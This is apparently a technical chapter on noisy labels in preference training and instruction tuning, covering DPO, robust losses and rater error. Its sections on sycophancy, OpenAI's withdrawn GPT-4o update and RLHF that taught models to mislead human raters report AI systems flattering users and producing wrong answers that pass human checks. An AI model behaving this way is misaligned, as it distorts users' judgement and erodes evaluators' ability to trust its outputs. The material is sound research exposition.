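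Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot directly, without a separate reward model. For the chatbot that best balances reward against the penalty, the reward of a response equals β · log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the chatbot and the reference model assign to the response. The constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO uses this expression in place of r. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The reward difference is then 0.5 · log 4, or 0.69, so about 67% of people should prefer the chosen response.

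### Slips and differences of taste

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise rates from earlier work. These include:

| Who or what chose | Dataset | Noise rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (questions for chatbots) | 19–37% |
| Language models | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| Language models | Chatbot Arena (users' conversations) | 22–36% |
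| Language models | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | 22% |
| Reward models | TL;DR | 21–27% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 35% |
| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

The common estimate that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong, which Liang, Chen and colleagues give in *ROPO* (2024), measures disagreement with a reference label that can itself be wrong. If two people each independently mislabel a fraction e of the pairs, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of them. A disagreement rate of 37% would mean that each person mislabels about 25% of the pairs.

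Even that calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a short summary of a football match and 40% prefer a detailed one. Two randomly chosen readers will disagree 48% of the time even if both pay full attention. The minority's labels aren't noise, and a reward model that learned to predict a 60% chance of a reader preferring the short summary would be correct.

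Comparing labels with a second model's preferences doesn't separate random errors from differences in taste either. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from a language model. Each disagreement could be an error by either model, or the two responses could be close in quality.

An engineer can better distinguish slips from stable tastes by showing annotators the same pair again after some time. An annotator who slipped will often choose differently the second time, while one with a stable taste should make the same choice. The engineer can also mix in pairs with an obvious answer, such as a correct response and an irrelevant one, because almost every wrong choice on those pairs is a slip. However, annotators may slip more often on long or difficult pairs, so this check can underestimate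 the overall rate.

### What flips do to learned rewards

Suppose a fraction e of the labels flip at random. People mark A as better either because they prefer it and the label survives, or because they prefer B and the label flips:

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e.

This is the two-class case of the formula for uniform noise, so flip rates below 50% leave the majority's preference unchanged for every pair. However, the flips shrink the learned reward differences:

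| People who prefer A | True reward difference | With 20% flips | With 30% flips | With 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Small differences in reward shrink to about 1 − 2e times their original size, where e is the fraction of labels flipped, and large differences shrink proportionally much more. If 30% of labels are flipped, no difference can exceed log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, however much better one response is. During reinforcement learning, smaller rewards have about the same effect as a stronger penalty, so the chatbot changes less than it should. Lowering the penalty weight β can compensate for the shrinkage of small differences but not for the extra shrinkage of large ones.

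The uneven shrinkage also conflicts with the Bradley–Terry model, in which reward differences must add up. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C. The model then implies that 98.8% prefer A to C. Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the first two reward differences to 0.66 each, which would put A ahead of C by 1.33, but the noisy labels for A and C imply a difference of only 0.82. Even with unlimited data, no set of rewards fits all three comparisons exactly.

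Flips can also be more common in one direction, for example if annotators favour whichever response they see first. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses a separate flip rate for each direction. Showing the responses in random order reduces the problem. If 10% of labels flip when the better response comes first and 30% when it comes second, random order gives every pair a 20% chance of a flipped label.

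### An unbiased loss and its cost

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived a loss that equals the clean loss on average. Call the corrected loss M. For a pair in which A is truly better, the label is right with probability 1 − e and flipped with probability e, so M must satisfy

(1 − e) · M(A, B) + e · M(B, A) = L(A, B).

The same equation must hold with A and B swapped. Solving the two equations gives

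M(chosen, rejected) = [(1 − e) · L(chosen, rejected) − e · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e).

At e = 0.3, the corrected loss is 1.75 times the ordinary loss minus 0.75 times the loss for the opposite label. If the model gives the better response a probability of 80%, the ordinary loss for a correct label is 0.22. The corrected loss is −0.82 when the label is right and 2.65 when it is flipped, so its average is 0.7 × (−0.82) + 0.3 × 2.65 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss for a correct label.

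The corrected losses vary much more from label to label than the clean ones. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for their method, robust DPO, that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e), so it needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. The factor is 1.6 at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Changing the loss couldn't reduce this factor, because the flips themselves remove at least that much information about the rewards. This is the preference version of the inverse-square rule for classifiers, with 1 − 2e as the margin between correct and wrong labels.

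The guarantee holds on average over flips, but a large model is trained on one fixed set of labels and can memorize them. In ordinary DPO, a pair's pull on the model weakens as the model fits its label. In robust DPO, the pull never falls below e/(1 − 2e), which is 0.75 at 30% flips, so the model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident in every label, including the flipped ones. The proof for the trained chatbot covers a simpler case in which only the last layer is trained, and it assumes that the engineer knows e.

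### Other losses and what they need to know

Conservative DPO is label smoothing for preference pairs. It minimizes

(1 − e) · L(chosen, rejected) + e · L(rejected, chosen),

so the model's target for every chosen response is 1 − e instead of 100%. This doesn't undo the shrinkage. If 90% of people prefer A and 30% of labels flip, the labels favour A 66% of the time. With e set to 0.3, conservative DPO then trains the model towards 0.4 × 66% + 30%, or 56%, which is even further from 90%.

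Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, used a different correction. If D is the difference between the two rewards, their loss is

−log[(exp(D) + a) / (exp(D) + 1)], with a = e/(1 − e).

Up to a constant, this loss is −log[(1 − e)σ(D) + eσ(−D)], which is the transition-matrix method described above applied to two classes. The loss can't exceed −log a, which is 0.85 when 30% of labels are flipped. As with the robust losses for classifiers, its gradient shrinks when the model strongly disagrees with a label.

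Wang and colleagues proved that e only needs to be an upper bound on the true flip rate. The proof assumes that everyone would choose the same response in each pair if nobody made a mistake, which rules out differences of taste. When tastes differ, setting e too high exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose 70% of people truly prefer A and no labels flip. With e set to 20%, the best-fitting estimate of that share is (0.7 − 0.2)/0.6, or 83%. With e at 30% or more, it is 100%, which amounts to counting the whole minority as mistaken.

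ROPO, the method of Liang and colleagues, does not require the flip rate as an input. It adds a large multiple of the robust loss 1 − p to the DPO loss, where p is the predicted probability of the chosen response. It also regularly drops the pairs with the highest loss. The engineer must choose how many to drop, and Liang and colleagues recommend 20%. ROPO generates new responses to the prompts from the dropped pairs and adds some of them to the data as rejected responses. The robust loss by itself pushes every prediction towards 0% or 100%. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer predictions could help protect minority preferences.

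Some methods estimate the probability that each label is wrong. *RE-PO* alternates between estimating which labels are correct and using those estimates to train the model. When 20% of labels were deliberately flipped, *PLC-DPO* estimated an average flip probability of 47% for the flipped pairs and 20% for the others. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unflipped one 73% of the time, so the method can reduce the weight of suspicious pairs but can't reliably identify individual flips.

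### Gains in experiments

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a task where they knew the correct labels. GPT-2 Large wrote film reviews, a sentiment classifier scored them, and the researchers built 10,000 preference pairs that favored positive reviews. With clean labels, DPO reached an average score of 0.99 out of 1. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO reached 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and robust DPO 0.99. The researchers used the true flip rate in this test, but on Anthropic's dialogue data, where that rate is unknown, they tried several values and chose 10%.

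Two later papers compared the losses on TL;DR. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with the dataset's own. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and had GPT-5 compare its summaries with those it wrote before preference training. The table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won with 0%, 20% and 40% added flips.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
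|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 59.4 / 56.6 / 49.4 | 69.6 / 61.0 / 57.0 |
| Robust DPO | 62.4 / 54.4 / 52.6 | 85.9 / 83.5 / 77.3 |
| ROPO | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 | – |
| Dr. DPO | – | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | – | 86.3 / 85.3 / 77.2 |

With 40% of preference labels flipped, robust DPO scored 3 points higher than DPO in one paper and 21 points higher in the other, so the experimental settings seem to matter about as much as the loss function. Conservative DPO barely helped in either paper. Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss, did best at this noise level.

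The best methods were already about 14 to 16 points ahead of DPO without added flips. Both teams attribute this lead to errors in the original labels. But the new losses also stop the model from becoming overconfident in correct labels, and ROPO trains on extra responses, so the lead doesn't measure existing noise. ROPO's smaller decline as flips were added, 3 points against 13 for DPO, is better evidence of robustness.

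In an ablation of ROPO on UltraFeedback with 40% of the preference labels flipped, Mistral-7B won 82.7% of comparisons when trained with DPO and 86.3% when trained with ROPO's loss. Dropping suspicious pairs raised the win rate to 88.1%, and adding new responses lowered it to 87.7%.

The effect of label noise also depends on training time. On TL;DR with 20% of the preference labels flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three with DPO, but rose from 68.8% to 77.8% with ROPO. An engineer who uses plain DPO on noisy pairs should therefore compare checkpoints from the first epoch before trying a new loss.

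Corrected losses can also improve standalone reward models. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B write 20 summaries and let a reward model choose the best. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, the chosen summary beat Llama's usual output 69.1% of the time when the reward model was trained with the ordinary loss, 68.6% with the unbiased loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, and 77.5% with the new loss.

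### How much noise preference training tolerates

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows with the noise rate. They worked with TL;DR and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data, in four steps:

1. They trained an 11-billion-weight reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth.
2. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a language model with 770 million weights, had it write eight responses to each prompt, and grouped these into four pairs.
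3. They labelled the pairs from the reward model's scores, with noise rates from 5% to 50%.
4. They trained T5-Large on the pairs with DPO and used the same reward model to compare its responses with those from before DPO.

Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. At 45% noise, the trained model still won more than half of its comparisons, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it won fewer than half.

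The inverse-square rule helps to explain this curve. By that rule, 100,000 pairs are equivalent to about 64,000 clean pairs at 10% noise, 16,000 at 30%, 4,000 at 40% and 1,000 at 45%. If the dataset is large, the first losses matter little, but near 50% noise the equivalent number of clean pairs falls almost to zero.

Reward models show a similar tolerance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on human ratings of response pairs. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered its accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 84.3% to 75.7%, and replacing all of them lowered it to 53.2%. A random choice between two responses is right half the time, so randomizing half the labels corresponds to a flip rate of roughly 25%.

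Gao and colleagues tried stronger regularization on T5-Large by raising β and the dropout rate (the share of the network's units that training switches off at random), but neither reliably reduced the damage from noise. Keeping only pairs with clearly different scores helped with two of their three kinds of noise, even though it removed more than half the data. But the scores came from the same reward model that determined the correct labels, and an engineer wouldn't have that model.

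### Whether the simulated errors follow a rule

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between their three kinds of noise, and concluded that the rate matters more than the type. They produced the errors in these ways:

- Random noise flips every pair with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise chooses A with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/γ), so close pairs flip more often. A larger γ means more noise.
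- Gaussian noise adds a random number to each reward and chooses the response with the higher total.

None of these random errors can teach a model a wrong rule. Stochastic noise is the Bradley–Terry model with all rewards divided by γ, so its "errors" are indistinguishable from differences of taste. At 30% stochastic noise on TL;DR, γ was 1.75, so a pair with a reward difference of 1 gets the wrong label 36% of the time, and a pair with a difference of 4 gets it 9% of the time. A model could predict which pairs are likely to be mislabeled, but the correct label is still more likely for every pair.

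Gao and colleagues intended Gaussian noise to represent the mistakes of an imperfect reward model. But a real reward model's mistakes depend on the text. If it overrates one long answer, it will tend to overrate the next, whereas Gaussian noise is independent for each answer. Their finding therefore holds for errors that average out, but provides little evidence about errors with a consistent direction.

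*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random label flips with flips that favour shorter responses. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data with each kind of flip. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pairs.

| Method and flips | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random | 63.3 | 62.3 | 62.9 | 58.5 | 57.0 |
| DPO, by length | 63.3 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
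| Dr. DPO, random | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |
| Dr. DPO, by length | 66.2 | 62.1 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 44.9 |

With DPO, flipping 10% of the labels by length did more harm than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO performed well with random flips but fell below 50% with length-based ones, probably because it had learned to prefer short responses. Once a model has learned this preference, the flipped pairs have a low loss, and Dr. DPO gives them more weight instead of less. GAPO, the paper's method, reduces the weight of pairs whose preference is most sensitive to a small change in the model. It did better than Dr. DPO but scored no higher than plain DPO at 40% length-based flips.

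Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, found the same weakness with a more complicated rule, which flipped pairs based on the responses' lengths, the model's uncertainty about the text and the difference between the rewards. On a dialogue dataset where most pairs had an obviously better response, Pythia-1B's accuracy with DPO fell from 98.9% with no flips to 83.5% with 20% of pairs flipped and 58.6% with 40% flipped. These figures are close to one minus the flip rate, as we'd expect from a model that has learned the flipping rule. Robust DPO did no better with 40% flipped, reaching 56.8%.

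Xu and colleagues' own method kept accuracy at 98.8%. It uses the same kind of loss as Wang and colleagues but estimates e for each pair from its features, starting early in training, when the model's preferences are still a useful check on the labels. The test favoured this method because the estimator's inputs included length, one of the features the researchers had used to create the flips. An engineer with human labels would first have to find out what the mistakes depend on.

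Real unreliable labels can also cancel the benefit of preference training. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt collected comparisons from small language models and from people with too little time to judge properly. DPO on these comparisons did not improve the models beyond supervised fine-tuning, although fine-tuning on equally unreliable demonstrations still helped somewhat. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, DPO helped even at 45% noise. Consistent mistakes could explain this difference, as well as the poor reward-modelling results in the weak-to-strong experiments, but the tasks and models differ too much to rule out other causes.

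## Mistakes that human raters share

Flipping labels by length did more harm than flipping them at random because the errors were all biased in the same direction. Human raters can produce this kind of error without any deliberate flipping if the same wrong answer appeals to most of them.

Suppose raters choose between a correct answer and a confident wrong one on each of 1,000 questions. In one group, every rater slips on 20% of the questions, independently of the others. In another, all the raters prefer the wrong answer on the same 200 questions. In a third, each rater has a 60% chance of choosing wrongly on those 200 questions and a 10% chance on the other 800. A single rater from any group gets 20% of the questions wrong, but majority votes have very different error rates:

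| Raters per question | Independent slips | Mistake shared by all | Mistake shared by most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 20% | 14.3% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 20% | 15.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% | 20% |

In the last column, voting helps at first by removing slips on the 800 easier questions. After that, it mostly makes the wrong answer more certain to win on the other 200. Collecting one label each for many more questions has a similar effect, because a model trained on them averages over similar questions. If the wrong answers share a confident tone, the model can learn to prefer that tone.

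Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. Two raters who make mistakes independently disagree on 32% of the questions, while two who make all the same mistakes never disagree, so the labels that can't be repaired look cleaner.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. It starts as a label error if raters rate a response that confirms a false belief above one that corrects it.

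Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a human preference for responses that agree with the user in 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the human choice in 71.3% of held-out pairs. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

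Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly on 266 misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers chose, without looking anything up, between a correction with an explanation and a persuasive defence of the false belief. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences, but by the calculation above, this helps only where most raters are right.

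The preference model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, favoured persuasive defences of 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When this model chose the best of 4,096 responses from a chatbot instructed to deceive, the chosen response was still sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A scorer that always preferred the truth would have reduced this to about 25%.

However, agreeing with a user who is right isn't a mistake. So in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge the user's claim and how far each response endorsed it. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

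| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogue data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the data that Sharma and colleagues used, the gap was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Part of the pattern may therefore come from raters correctly rewarding agreement, although the study's regression also accounted for truthfulness. A model could still learn the wrong rule from such labels, because "agree with the user" fits them almost as well as "agree when the user is right".

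Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena has the largest gap for invalid claims, and its voters judge answers to their own prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had conjectured that labels are more sycophantic when the prompt's writer also rates the responses, since the writer may share the misconception. The results fit this conjecture but don't establish it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, instructions and raters.

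People who ask for advice can also be poor judges of whether it helped them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. Some read about a conflict in which other people had judged the user to be in the wrong, and others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both experiments, sycophantic responses made participants more convinced that the user, or they themselves, had been right, and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated these responses about 9% higher in quality, so training on their ratings would have rewarded the responses that distorted their judgement.

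Removing visibly sycophantic pairs from preference data may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models became more sycophantic through DPO on data without overt examples. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, the data marked it as the better one just 10.6% of the time. The increase in sycophancy depended on which models had written the chosen and rejected responses, so wrong labels are only one possible source of sycophancy.

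### How optimization enlarges a small preference

Random label flips shrink the difference between two rewards, but a shared mistake can reverse its sign. Suppose 60% of raters prefer agreement with a certain false belief to a correction. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry model then gives agreement a higher reward than the correction, by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Reinforcement learning with penalty strength β ideally multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the chatbot originally agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, and all agreeing responses have the same reward, as do all corrections, the outcome is:

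| Penalty strength β | Chatbot agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 94% |

A modest majority among raters can therefore become nearly constant behavior in the chatbot. Shapira and colleagues proved a more general version for responses with varying rewards. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, agreement gets a higher average reward than a correction when the average log-odds that raters prefer it are positive. A simple majority isn't always enough to make that average positive. If nine of ten agreeing responses beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

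One test of how often real reward models favour agreement used questions on which a user suggests a wrong answer, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses generated for each. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on these prompts and reduced it on the rest. The test didn't include the labels used to train the reward models, so some of the errors may arise because the models themselves have difficulty recognizing correct answers.

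Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest reward penalty on agreeing with false beliefs that prevents such agreement from rising above its original rate. In the example above, this penalty is 0.41. But to apply it, the engineer needs a way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, and the raters' labels did not provide that information.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

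OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI relied on the users' response.

OpenAI's A/B test had the same weakness as a validation set labelled by the rules that caused the errors in the training labels. If users like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them also scores well with new users, and a larger test only makes the result look more certain. The episode wasn't a controlled experiment, however, because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

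### Raters who can't check the answer

Raters are most likely to share a mistake when they have to judge by appearance. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how reinforcement learning affects such judgements. In one task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

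Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. A false approval is a wrong output that a rater accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, points | Raters' error rate, before / after | False approvals, before / after |
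|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. But the later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test a rater wrote.

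In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the original paper's question-answering results. They found that the training code cut each story to at most 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what remained. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right.

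Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena setting with Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the improvement depended on the full story. They didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the improved model's remaining errors would have misled raters.

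In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the original researchers say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check long texts. But their own raters had the story, and cutting it for the model that writes the answers doesn't imitate any limitation of raters. The programming result is stronger evidence. The experiment's code also shortened roughly a third of the problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

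### A few accurate labels among many cheap ones

Correcting a mistake that raters share takes labels from people who don't make it, not more labels from the same raters. Even a small sample of these labels helps measure the error rate. If experts check 200 random questions from the example at the start of this section, they should find about 40 wrong labels, enough to estimate the 20% error rate to within about 6 percentage points.

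When buying labels for training, an engineer must decide how to divide the budget between cheap and accurate ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024) compared mixtures of the two in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, assuming that an accurate label costs ten times as much as a cheap one. They took the cheap labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B and trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA, first on the cheap labels and then on the accurate ones. The table gives the best results, averaged over three two-class language tasks, with each budget expressed as the number of accurate labels it could buy.

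| Budget | Best accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best mixture is about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 accurate ones. The model learns most of what it can from the cheap labels, after which accurate labels add more per unit of cost. A small budget doesn't cover enough accurate labels to train on, and cheap labels are no longer worth buying once the budget is large.

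Mallen and Belrose also tried using the accurate labels on the examples where the model was least certain after the first stage. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, a difference within the variation between runs, and made no difference at most other budgets. The method could work badly against shared mistakes, because a model that has learned such a mistake may be confident where it is wrong. An engineer should therefore have experts check some random examples as well.

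These experiments used a small model's mistakes rather than people's. They suggest that a modest number of accurate labels can help offset systematic errors, but the best mix of accurate and flawed labels could be quite different for human raters.

### Helping raters, and how far experts agree

Language models can also help raters with each judgement. Wen and colleagues list several methods: breaking a task into parts, writing test cases, criticizing an answer, and debating it with another model. They note that researchers had rarely tested these methods on subtle, misleading errors, where raters most need help.

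Discussion between raters is another option. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion, barely above chance, and 68% afterwards for judgements the researchers were strongly confident in. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix, while others were about whether a technique would work.

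Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair who had held a separate discussion, so the increase can't simply come from one partner persuading the other. But the figure reflects the effects of both discussion and the selection of confident judgements, and doesn't show how much each contributed.

The final benchmark included only confident judgements with a difference of at least two points on a five-point scale. This left 92 pairs of proposals, with an estimated agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched the labels 60% of the time, so it couldn't yet replace the experts.

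If every pair had a right answer and the experts' errors were independent and equally common, 77% agreement would mean that each expert was wrong about 13% of the time. A perfect judge would match only about 87% of one expert's labels. Adding more experts could remove these independent errors, but the labels would converge on the view that most experts hold. If that view is wrong, measuring agreement won't expose the error, and a model trained on the labels would learn it. Checking the labels would require evidence from outside the panel, such as the results of carrying out the proposed research.

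## Wrong answers in instruction data and wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

A preference label marks which of two finished responses is preferred. In instruction tuning, a model learns to write the response itself, and each token of the training response acts as a separate label. Training minimizes the average cross-entropy loss over these tokens.

Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pencils, 5 pencils are broken, and a training response works out how many are usable: "12 × 8 = 96. 96 − 5 = 81. The answer is 81." The correct answer is 91, so anyone counting wrong responses would count the whole example as noise. But if each number, word and symbol is one token, 15 of the 17 tokens also belong in the correct solution, and the second "81" only copies the first. A model can still learn from this response to multiply first and then subtract. The unrelated answers and translations in the experiments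 on GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 had no such useful parts.

### Local slips and errors that spread

The harm from a mistake depends on whether later steps build on it. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a language model with 410 million weights, on 20,000 worked solutions that a program had generated for tasks such as adding numbers or finding a median. They introduced errors in two ways:

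- Static noise changes digits after the program has finished, so later steps still use the right values: "12 × 8 = 46. 96 − 5 = 91."
- Dynamic noise changes a number while the program is running, so later steps use the wrong value: "12 × 8 = 46. 46 − 5 = 41."

The model learned to add perfectly even when static noise made 70% of the digits in every worked addition wrong. At 90%, it learned nothing. This fits the 90% limit for uniform noise with ten classes, if a changed digit is equally likely to become any of the nine others. Without worked steps, the model was much more sensitive to noise, and its accuracy fell steadily towards zero as the share of noisy examples rose to 100%.

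Dynamic noise did more harm. When each new number had more than a 50% chance of being wrong, the model failed at every task. In the median task, it could no longer reliably learn to divide by two when that chance exceeded 30%. Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a model draws on several earlier steps to predict the next one, so correct steps can outweigh a local error. After a dynamic error, the later steps all support the wrong value. However, one dynamic error makes many later digits wrong, so equal rates of the two kinds of noise don't mean equal numbers of wrong tokens.

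### Learning from solutions with wrong answers

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, tested whether solutions that end in a wrong answer are worth keeping. They had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each problem, then fine-tuned smaller models on human solutions, on generated solutions with correct final answers, or on generated solutions with wrong ones. In some runs, they used human solutions that Gemma-2-27B had paraphrased.

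The table gives the best test accuracy during training. MBPP contains short programming problems, and Countdown requires a calculation that reaches a target from given numbers.

| Task and model | Human | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 | – |
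| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 | – |
| MBPP, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 | – |

Solutions with wrong answers beat human solutions in all of these comparisons. But the 2-point gain on MATH is only ten problems out of 500, and Gemma-2-2B already scored 17% without fine-tuning, with four examples in its prompt. The gains on GSM8K are much larger.

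Chandra and colleagues explain the results partly by how closely the solutions resemble the model's own output. At the start of training on MATH, Gemma-2-2B had a loss of 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.58 on generated ones. Tokens with a low predicted probability change the weights most, so a model trained on human solutions may largely learn to imitate unfamiliar wording. Paraphrasing raised accuracy without changing the mathematics, which supports this explanation. But it lowered the model's perplexity on the solutions only from 4.00 to 3.87, so clearer steps may also have helped.

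Similarity can't make up for bad reasoning. The researchers replaced 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the correct-answer solutions with completely flawed ones that had nearly the same starting loss, and Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MATH fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. Trained only on flawed solutions, the model did worse than the 12% it had scored without any examples or fine-tuning.

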